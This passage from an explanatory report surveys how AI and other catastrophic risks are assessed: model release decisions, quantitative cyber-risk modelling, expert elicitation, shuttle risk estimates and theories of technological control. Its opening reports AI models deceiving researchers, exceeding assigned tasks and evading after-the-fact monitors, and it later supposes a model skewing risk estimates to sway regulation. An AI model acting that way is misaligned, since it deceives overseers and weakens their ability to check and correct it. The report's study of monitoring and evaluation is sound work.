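Tests also reveal a failure only if testers notice it. One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitoring tools would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. The tools that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led them to treat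 the environment as simulated. Its new tools for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

### When results change a release

A bad test result can stop a release, so tests can be useful even if they don't prove safety. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been expected in October but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. The model was also expected to work much better without human help than GPT-6 Astra, which would have made those faults more dangerous.

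The decision was commercially costly enough to be good evidence that OpenAI took the results seriously. OpenAI made the decision itself, based on its own tests and standards. Seven weeks later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

A test can affect a release even when its result is uncertain. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out that the model had critical cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September.

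Outside testers have less control over what happens to their findings. Still, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside testers can confirm a developer's claims, contribute independent methods and supply missing expertise. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra led to a change before release, and Anthropic credits American and British government testers with having "materially improved the security of our systems". Outside review can also change how a company describes a risk. After examining part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

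These are favourable examples, and the companies or their testers chose to publish them. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for a broader pattern across 449 reports on advanced AI models, published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classed 211 of these as possible safety hazards by the standards of the companies' own published frameworks, and 179 met their criteria for a significant risk.

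For 154 of the 179 findings (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. They found that 40 of the 211 findings had influenced government policy, and only one had led to binding action.

The 86% figure may include findings that companies acted on, because a response counts only if the company itself publishes the change and credits the finding. SecureBio's account of OpenAI's correction, for example, would not be enough on its own. But if a company doesn't disclose what it changed, outsiders can't check whether the correction worked.

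## How is the likelihood of an event without precedent estimated?

To estimate the likelihood of a catastrophe that has never happened, analysts break the event into parts, estimate each part from whatever evidence they can find and combine the results. They can't count past cases, as they can with car crashes. A government or company deciding whether a release is safe enough may want this estimate as well as test results, which can show how often an AI model refuses dangerous requests but not how often anyone will come to harm.

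### The basic calculation

Most of these estimates multiply three quantities:

Expected harm per year = frequency of the initiating event × probability that the chain of events completes × size of the harm

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, work through an example about ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment. They assume that ten criminal groups target small businesses without using AI, and that each makes 200 attempts a year. About 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

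10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

They then compared part of this result with an outside figure. Their assumptions imply that the ten groups, about 100 people, collect some $20 million a year in ransom. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the trade collected ransom at the same rate per person, the total would be about $600 million. The company Chainalysis put actual ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million, so the assumptions are at least plausible. Nobody can make such a comparison for a disaster that has never occurred.

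### SaferAI's six steps

The example uses a method developed at SaferAI, a research organisation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into six steps.

Analysts begin by choosing scenarios. For cyberattacks, they combine types of attacker, target and method into about 560 scenarios. They discard the unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military systems, and select a few to represent the rest (nine in the cyber study). This selection favours attacks that resemble past ones, a bias that Murray and colleagues consider acceptable for a 12-month forecast.

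The second step is to divide each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate. Frequency is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each one makes. Experts estimate the two separately because AI might attract new criminals or make existing ones faster. They estimate the probability of success in stages, each conditional on the one before. Smaller questions are easier to answer, but if experts imagine different circumstances for each one, the combined estimate may not match any attack that could really happen.

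Next, analysts estimate the baseline risk, which assumes attackers make little or no use of AI. They use incident reports and historical rates, then ask a specialist to review the figures. To test whether this review would catch mistakes, SaferAI falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three.

The fourth step is to choose *key risk indicators*, measurements of an AI system that might show how much it would help an attacker. SaferAI used two benchmarks of 40 tasks each. Cybench's tasks are puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench's involve real software flaws. Neither measures how well a model can deceive people, although some of the scenarios depend on that.

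Experts then estimate the *uplift*, or how much AI would change each quantity. They imagine a model that reliably solves every task up to a certain difficulty but usually fails at harder ones, and estimate how many groups would attempt the attack if they had it and how often they would succeed. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty, so that analysts can later use a new model's test scores to look up its estimated risk.

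The last step is to combine the answers by *Monte Carlo simulation*. For each question, each expert gives a best guess and a range, and the analysts fit a curve that shows how likely the expert considers each value. In each run, a computer draws one value at random from each of a single expert's curves and multiplies the values. It repeats this many thousands of times, and the spread of results shows how uncertain the combined estimate is. Using one expert per run keeps a pessimist's estimates from being mixed with those of other experts.

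The output is a statement such as "there is a 90% chance that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year", which a regulator can compare with a limit. The US Federal Aviation Administration already sets such a limit, requiring failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

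### What the cyber study found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI available in October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor consistently accounted for most of the increase, whether the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate or the damage per attack.

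The ranges are wide. These are two of the estimates for ransomware attacks on small businesses, with the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile in brackets:

| Quantity | Without AI | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.65m ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.53m) |

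The most likely number of groups rises from 10 to 12 with the AI of 2025, but the upper end of the range is about 15 times the lower end. The number could therefore fall, or rise nearly sixfold. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. One explanation is that unreliable AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers. Another is statistical. For quantities such as cost, the analysts calculate the average from the lowest, most likely and highest values:

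Average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline estimate is most likely 10 but could be anything from 0 to 100. The average, counting the most likely value four times, is (0 + 40 + 100) ÷ 6, or about 23. If the estimate with AI is also most likely 10 but ranges only from 5 to 20, the average is about 11. The risk appears to halve because the second estimator was more confident. Murray and colleagues noticed that such narrowing had lowered some of their results.

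Multiplying a baseline frequency by an uplift factor doesn't work for a kind of attack that nobody has attempted, because the baseline is zero and the result will be zero too. Analysts have to estimate the new frequency directly instead, with no historical rate to anchor it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that threats nobody has imagined would need a different approach altogether.

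Their method also handles extreme outcomes poorly. The experts gave ranges for the average damage of an attack, not for the worst possible attack. If one attack in 10,000 did a million times the usual damage, it would account for about 99% of the expected harm, but an expert thinking about typical attacks could easily overlook it. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately. They also held defences constant and assumed that attackers could get around an AI model's safeguards, both of which could make the estimates too high.

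### A Bayesian network built around a threshold

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting from a decision instead of the attack, such as whether a regulator should require an audit or a pause in deployment. A Bayesian network could then connect the relevant factors, which can include defences as well as attackers' abilities, to calculate the probability that the risk has passed the threshold for that action.

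Such a network lets analysts update an estimate as evidence arrives. Suppose that they think there is a 10% chance that a new model would substantially help attackers. They have a test that 80% of helpful models would pass, along with 20% of unhelpful ones. If the model passes, the probability that it would help becomes

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

If it fails, the probability drops to about 3%. Someone who started at 50% would reach 80% on the same evidence, so the starting estimate matters a great deal when there are few tests.

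SaferAI also represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks, so the two proposals differ more in purpose than in mathematics. SaferAI models particular attacks in detail, while Jackson, Raman and their co-authors model the wider system that determines whether risk is acceptable.

The wider view requires many more estimates, because each extra yes-or-no influence on a factor doubles the number of probabilities analysts need for it. Like fault trees, standard networks also can't contain loops. They can represent AI making attacks more profitable and the profits attracting more attackers, but not those attackers prompting better defences that make attacks less profitable again. Analysts can get around this by copying each factor for every month or year, which multiplies the number of estimates they need.

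Jackson and colleagues found that most current models treat their quantities as independent, which removes some of the work of estimation. SaferAI's model, for example, doesn't link the success rate to the number of attackers, though more people would presumably attempt easier attacks.

Ignoring a connection between the number of attackers and their success rate distorts the average number of successful attacks somewhat, and the chance of a very bad year much more. Suppose there will be either 10 or 30 attackers, each making one attempt, and the success rate will be either 5% or 15%, with even odds for each. If the two are unrelated, the average is 2 successful attacks, and there is a 25% chance of the worst combination, which averages 4.5. If the higher success rate always comes with 30 attackers, the average rises to 2.5 and the chance of the worst combination doubles to 50%.

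Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop of 22 specialists who increasingly agreed that the field would need several models. Weather forecasters already combine models with different assumptions. Two AI risk models might give different estimates of annual damage but the same ranking of precautions by how much harm they prevent, and that ranking may be all a decision-maker needs. The matching rankings would be weaker evidence if both models shared a mistaken assumption.

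### Asking experts

Both approaches depend on *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting experts' judgements. Researchers at RAND developed the best-known version, the *Delphi method*, in the 1950s. Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Their answers are anonymous, which makes it harder for a senior or forceful member to sway the others.

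SaferAI used a variant called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Experts first give their own estimates, then discuss them as a group and revise them in private. For each quantity, they state the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. Letting them choose this confidence level seems to reduce the common tendency to give ranges that are too narrow.

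An expert is *calibrated* if events they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, analysts first ask experts questions whose answers only the analysts know. They then give more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true answer as often as they should and are narrow enough to be useful. Analysts have to assume that this skill carries over to events that have never happened.

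The cyber study had no such questions for its main estimates. Murray and colleagues instead checked whether experts who disagreed with the group also gave wider ranges, as they might if they knew they could be wrong. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, and averaged 0.38. It does not measure accuracy, because the whole group could be mistaken. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline figure, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

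Suitable experts are also scarce. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. A single scenario required up to 50 estimates from each of them, with ranges and reasons, followed by a second round. SaferAI had the resources to do this for only one of its nine scenarios.

Paté-Cornell recommends asking experts only about the parts of a problem in which they have real experience, since some don't recognize the limits of their knowledge. This is good advice for a reactor, where one engineer can judge the pumps and another the pipes. It is harder to follow for AI, because nobody has experience of a criminal group using a model that doesn't exist yet.

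### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of people. It described five imaginary specialists with different backgrounds to the model and asked it to estimate each quantity as each specialist would.

In the one scenario that people also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of people's on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than people's. Multiplying the estimates together compounded these differences, so the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large when calculated from people's estimates as from the simulated experts'.

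The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the people did, perhaps only because one model was playing all five roles. A second round of estimates didn't improve the results. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable AI model, which is inconsistent because that model was supposed to be able to do everything the less capable one could.

Jackson and colleagues raise the objection that it is circular to use AI-simulated experts to judge the danger of AI systems of much the same design. If developers generally underestimate some danger because the published literature neglects it, a model trained on that literature will probably neglect it too. A more capable model might also skew its answers to influence how people regulate models like it. Jackson and colleagues don't rule out simulated experts, but they want people to oversee them and researchers to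 test them against known outcomes. Agreement with human experts is a weak test, because nobody has shown that the humans were right.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle is a rare case in which estimates of a disaster's likelihood can be compared with a long record. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the 1986 breakup of the *Challenger*, found that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

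NASA then began to calculate the risk from fault trees, event trees and test data:

| Estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle on one flight |
|---|---|
| Managers, before the *Challenger* accident | 1 in 100,000 |
| Study for the Galileo space probe, late 1980s | 1 in 78 (range 1 in 36 to 1 in 168) |
| Study in 1995 | About 1 in 145 |
| Late 1990s | About 1 in 250 |
| End of the programme, 2011 | About 1 in 90 |
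| Retrospective estimate for the early flights, 2011 | About 1 in 10 |

NASA lost two of its 135 shuttle flights, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, or about one in 68. The managers' figure was too optimistic by a factor of more than 1,000. Every later calculation was within a factor of four of the overall record, so breaking the problem into parts clearly helped. But the estimates became more reassuring in the years before the loss of *Columbia*, when they should have been a warning.

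For the retrospective analysis, Teri Hamlin and colleagues at NASA started with the risk model from the end of the programme and worked backwards, restoring the faults that engineers had since fixed. They concluded that the early flights had been about ten times as dangerous as the last ones. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It then fell in steps after accidents exposed those causes.

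That analysis was done in hindsight, so it isn't an independent check. If the risk was one in ten per flight, NASA had about an 8% chance of completing the 24 successful flights before the *Challenger* accident (0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08). Either NASA was lucky or the retrospective figure is somewhat too high. Either way, the run of successes made the shuttle look safer than it was.

Shuttle analysts knew the design, could test the parts and had dozens of flights to learn from, advantages that analysts of AI lack. Their estimate was still off by a factor of four, which suggests that much larger errors are likely for catastrophes with no record.

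### Forecasts of extinction and engineered epidemics

Forecasters can also estimate the chance of a catastrophe directly, without a model of its parts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran a tournament with 80 experts on catastrophic risks and related subjects and 89 *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary political and economic events. They spent months forecasting, exchanging arguments and trying to persuade each other. These were their median estimates for the period up to 2100:

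| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

In a follow-up, the institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical discuss their differences for about eight weeks. The two groups barely moved towards each other. The worried group finished with a median estimate of 20% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group finished with 0.12%. Most of the disagreement was about the distant future and how the world generally works, so few events in the next several years could settle it.

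By 2025 the institute could score many of the tournament's short-term questions. Both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%.

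The experts' better record on AI doesn't show that they are right about extinction. Across all the short-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and more accurate individuals were neither more nor less worried about the long term. But underestimating how fast AI would improve removes one reason for confidence in the lower extinction estimates, since some forecasters may have thought the danger was remote partly because they expected the technology to take longer.

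In a 2025 study, the institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics, whether deliberate or accidental. The median specialist estimated a 0.3% chance per year of one that killed more than 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI model matched a team of expert virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, it fell to about 0.4%.

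Most of the specialists expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but when the institute had the test run on existing models, one had already reached it. By the specialists' reasoning, the risk was therefore about five times the baseline.

That inference depends on the test being a good guide to real danger. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those without it, which suggests that test scores can rise faster than practical ability. The annual figures are also almost impossible to check, because ten years without such an epidemic would be likely under either estimate. The chance is 86% if the risk is 1.5% a year and 97% if it is 0.3%.

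### Whether to use the numbers

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate. Analysts can count similar events, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from craters and observations of the sky, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has happened. Analysts can also derive a probability from a well-tested theory, but no such theory exists. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing it as a number makes it seem more authoritative than it is.

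A good record on ordinary questions doesn't show skill at judging tiny probabilities. A common scoring rule squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 30% incurs a penalty of 0.09, a forecast of 1% incurs 0.0001, and a forecast of 0.01% incurs almost none. Someone who exaggerates every remote danger a hundredfold can therefore still rank among the best forecasters. Exposing the error would take hundreds of separate 1% forecasts, and nobody can observe that many possible extinctions.

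Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer policies that make sense whatever the true probability is, such as strengthening society's defences, but some decisions depend on the probability. For example, a costly precaution might be worthwhile only if the risk it removes is more than 0.01% a year. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the superforecasters' figure for extinction by AI is about 0.005% a year and the experts' is about 0.04%. The precaution would not be worthwhile on the superforecasters' figure, but it could be on the experts' if it removed enough of the risk. A government would have to decide whether to adopt it even if it endorsed neither estimate.

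Analysts can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened from the events that would have to coincide for it to occur. Paté-Cornell argues for explicit numbers because verbal assessments such as "the risk is small" tend to mix what people know with what they fear or want, and to ignore connections between events. Nobody can use such assessments to compare two dangers or divide a budget between them. After a disaster, people often explain that they dismissed a rare failure because it seemed too unlikely to consider, and Paté-Cornell wants them to have to make that decision openly beforehand.

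For example, in 1990 Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck calculated which of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles mattered most, and found that about 15% of them accounted for some 85% of the risk from tile failure. NASA could use this to decide where to inspect first even if the estimate of the total risk was wrong. *Columbia* was later lost because of damage to the heat shield panels on the edge of its wing, which the study didn't cover.

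These positions overlap. Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to a single figure for an outcome that nobody can break down into parts with evidence for each, and Paté-Cornell's method needs such parts. That method therefore gives more support to estimates like SaferAI's, in which readers can dispute the number of criminal groups or the cost of an attack, than to a direct forecast of extinction. But more of a scenario's parts rest on judgement alone as it moves from ordinary crime towards catastrophe.

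Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggest estimating the losses a catastrophe would cause without estimating its likelihood. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States created a programme in which the government shares the cost of very large terrorism losses with insurers. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what they would have to pay. All but the smallest insurers have been required to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of the relevant companies respond. For one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, the estimated losses totalled more than $240 billion. Carpenter and colleagues want the government to do the same for AI catastrophes, and note that the existing programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

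The 2026 scenario combined an attack on data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a cloud-computing company. Recamara (2026) reports in *TRIA has never paid a claim* that insured losses in the scenario came to $14.6 billion, 88% of them in a type of coverage the programme was not designed to handle. Finding such a gap is useful no matter how unlikely the attack is.

The insurers estimate only the size of the harm, not its likelihood. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriters to give less weight to the least plausible catastrophes, but insurers who receive a fixed scenario have no reason to judge how plausible it is. They are also pricing damage to buildings, lost business and injuries, for which they have long records of claims. Those records would help them estimate losses from an AI-enabled cyberattack on a power grid, but would help much less with a world war, which insurance policies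 usually exclude. The loss estimates are also untested, because the programme has never had to pay a claim.

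## Why is it hard to establish the outcome in advance?

Nobody has been able to compare the insurers' figures, or any other estimate of an unprecedented catastrophe, with the real event. Even if somebody could, the reasoning behind an estimate might still be faulty, people might react to the estimate, and the technology might change once it is in use.

### Nothing to check the model against

Insurers can compare a model of flood losses with records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model of an AI catastrophe can't be validated until there are outcomes to compare it with, and the model is meant to help people avoid those outcomes. Some of the existing evidence is also getting worse. To estimate how much AI adds to cybercrime, analysts need a baseline of attacks carried out without it, and that baseline is disappearing as criminals adopt AI.

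The absence of a disaster doesn't prove that the risk assessment was sound. *Social Control of Technological Risks* discusses recombinant DNA and the particle colliders, where scientists assessed a possible catastrophe, went ahead and saw no disaster. It tentatively counts both as successes, but accepts that the assessments may have been "ceremonial or ritualistic" and that humanity may have been lucky.

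Jackson and colleagues reply that a model only needs to help people make reasonable decisions, and they suggest partial checks. Analysts can vary each input to see which ones matter. If doubling the number of attackers hardly changes the result, an error in that number matters little. Analysts can also compare one part of a model with an experiment, such as an uplift study. Finally, they can list the model's assumptions and revise it when one of them fails, for example because a much more capable AI system has come out.

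*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) suggests another check, which is to test a model on smaller and more common accidents if it also predicts those.

All these checks are better at showing that a model is wrong than that it is right. For example, a reactor model might correctly predict how many valves will stick but be wrong about how often a stuck valve leads to a melted core.

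### The argument may be wrong

Suppose that a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is really the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

The vertical bar means "given". In their illustration, there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it is:

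(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The probability is now about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so the total would still be about one in a million if the scientists lowered their figure to one in a trillion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* mentions that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. At that level, only the chance of a mistake matters to the total. For a common risk, the chance of a mistake makes little difference, perhaps raising 10% to 10.001%.

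Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw rate of one in 1,000 is optimistic. Journals retract only about six in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests that the figure would be between one and ten in 1,000 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though they have every reason to be careful. Long arguments give more opportunities for error. The supernova argument about strangelets has around 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake, which is far larger than the risk the argument was meant to rule out.

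Some errors are easier to find than others. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A second team could have noticed the mismatch. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which generates heat inside the planet. Rechecking his arithmetic would not have revealed this heat source. Ord and colleagues used the Castle Bravo nuclear test as an example of a faulty model, attributing the error to a neglected lithium reaction, but Bates and Chadwick have since rejected that explanation.

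The most uncertain number in the formula is the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Something can be safe even when the argument for its safety is wrong. Critics worried that allowing for flawed arguments would forbid even dropping a pencil. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no riskier than holding on to it. The colliders were different because physicists had described possible mechanisms for a catastrophe. If society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths, and only one in 10,000 such safety arguments was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it overconfident to assume the chance was that low without a further argument.

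They also applied the formula to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion should stand, the 10% chance that their method is right raises the estimate to about one in 10 million.

Their main remedy is to find independent arguments for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Most of this benefit is lost if the arguments share a source of error, and they may well rely on the same theory.

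Safety cases for AI have the same problem at much higher probabilities. Suppose a developer argues that the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, but an outside reviewer estimates a 5% chance that the argument is unsound and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is. The total chance of catastrophe is then about 0.6%, and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

### People react

People often change their behaviour in response to a new technology or a forecast, which makes the outcome hard to predict. When cars become more fuel-efficient, for example, driving gets cheaper and people drive more. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that this can cancel up to a third of the fuel saved. An engineer who measured a car's efficiency perfectly could therefore still be wrong about how much fuel it would save overall.

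Attackers and defenders also react to each other, sometimes within hours. Building these reactions into a risk model requires many more estimates, so Jackson and colleagues mention keeping models simple and replacing them often, or simulating what each participant does, as alternatives. Some specialists at their workshop doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up.

A warning can also lead people to prevent the event it predicts. In the late 1990s, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that stored years as two digits and might have mistaken 2000 for 1900. Few serious failures followed. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been exaggerated. Countries that did much less also had few serious failures, which supports the second view, although they may have benefited from software that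 others had repaired.

Other warnings make the danger worse. For example, a government warned that a rival can track its missile submarines may put its forces on higher alert, even if the warning is mistaken.

Forecasters can partly avoid the problem by making conditional forecasts, as the specialists on human-caused epidemics did when they estimated the risk with and without safeguards. A government can use the difference to decide whether the safeguards are worth having. Once it adopts them, though, nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so the higher estimate remains untested.

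### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984), partly in response to Three Mile Island, that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both *interactively complex* and *tightly coupled*. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that its designers didn't plan and its operators can't easily see. It is tightly coupled if each step quickly triggers the next, with little slack and few chances to stop. When a system is both, small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them.

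Adding safety devices may not solve this, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow also saw a conflict in managing such systems. Operators need freedom to deal with surprises, but tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions without delay. He advised abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but tolerating and improving systems such as chemical plants and aviation.

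Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that ran hazardous systems with few accidents. On US aircraft carriers, they found that officers followed a strict hierarchy in routine work but, when things got busy, deferred to whoever knew most. Even a junior sailor who saw a danger could halt flight operations. Crews trained constantly, checked each other's work and could report their own mistakes without punishment.

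In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons and found more support for Perrow than expected. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired incorrectly and sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. A list of hazards written beforehand would probably not have included this sequence of events.

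Civilian systems have a more encouraging record. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts aviation and nuclear power as well managed, even though analysts cannot fully calculate their risks. Engineers have built in several layers of protection, a fairly small number of competent organisations operate the equipment, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 killed about 35 people soon afterwards, and experts projected about 4,000 later deaths from cancer. By comparison, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010.

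This record shows that a technology can have unforeseen interactions without being unacceptably dangerous. It doesn't refute Perrow, who argued that accidents would happen but didn't establish how often they would happen or how many people they would kill. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that a few decades may be too short to judge a system whose worst accidents are very rare.

The successful organisations also learned from years of minor failures, which the developer of a new technology doesn't have before release. A technology that spreads widely is also harder to manage this way. Nuclear plants are few and closely watched, whereas many thousands of organisations can connect the same AI model to their own software.

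### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Early on, a technology has few users and its effects depend on choices nobody has made yet. Later, as with petrol cars, companies have invested in it and people have organised their lives around it.

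*Social Control of Technological Risks* objects that a new technology often does harm in familiar ways. An engineer can predict the pollution from a new kind of engine by working out what it burns and emits. Regulators typically let the number of cars grow before they cleaned up the exhaust, but they did catch up. The dilemma is more serious when the mechanism of harm is itself new. Manufacturers had used chlorofluorocarbons for decades before scientists discovered in the 1970s that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. The dilemma is also serious when the harm depends on how people choose to use a very general technology, and the paper lists AI among the technologies that are hard to define and control. Regulators can also catch up only if the early damage can be repaired.

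Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was hopeless. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) emphasises that the dilemma results partly from human decisions and institutions, which people can change. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many writers cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies. Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open and choosing designs whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. That favours many small units over a few huge ones, though smaller units sacrifice some economies of scale. He was wary of projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the Space Shuttle.

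Collingridge also wanted continued public scrutiny after a decision, because experts tend to defend technologies they are committed to. Genus and Stirling criticise the lack of detail about who should take part and how they could influence powerful organisations.

*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two other ways to deal with this problem. Governments can write rules that are easy to revise as knowledge improves, or researchers can study possible futures early, including how people might respond to different regulations. Predicting those futures is still difficult, but the research may show which rules people would accept.

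Developers use *staged release* to try to learn a technology's effects while it is still easy to change. In February 2019 OpenAI published only a small version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text. It released larger versions over the following months, and the full model in November, after saying that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

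Staged release works best when a harm appears early and on a small scale. A harm that depends on millions of users, or on a rival government's reaction, may not show up during a limited release. Other developers may also publish something similar in the meantime. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Would survivors see a misleading record?

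People can't discover a past catastrophe that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to discover it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record therefore makes hazards such as asteroids, enormous volcanic eruptions and nearby exploding stars look less dangerous than they are.

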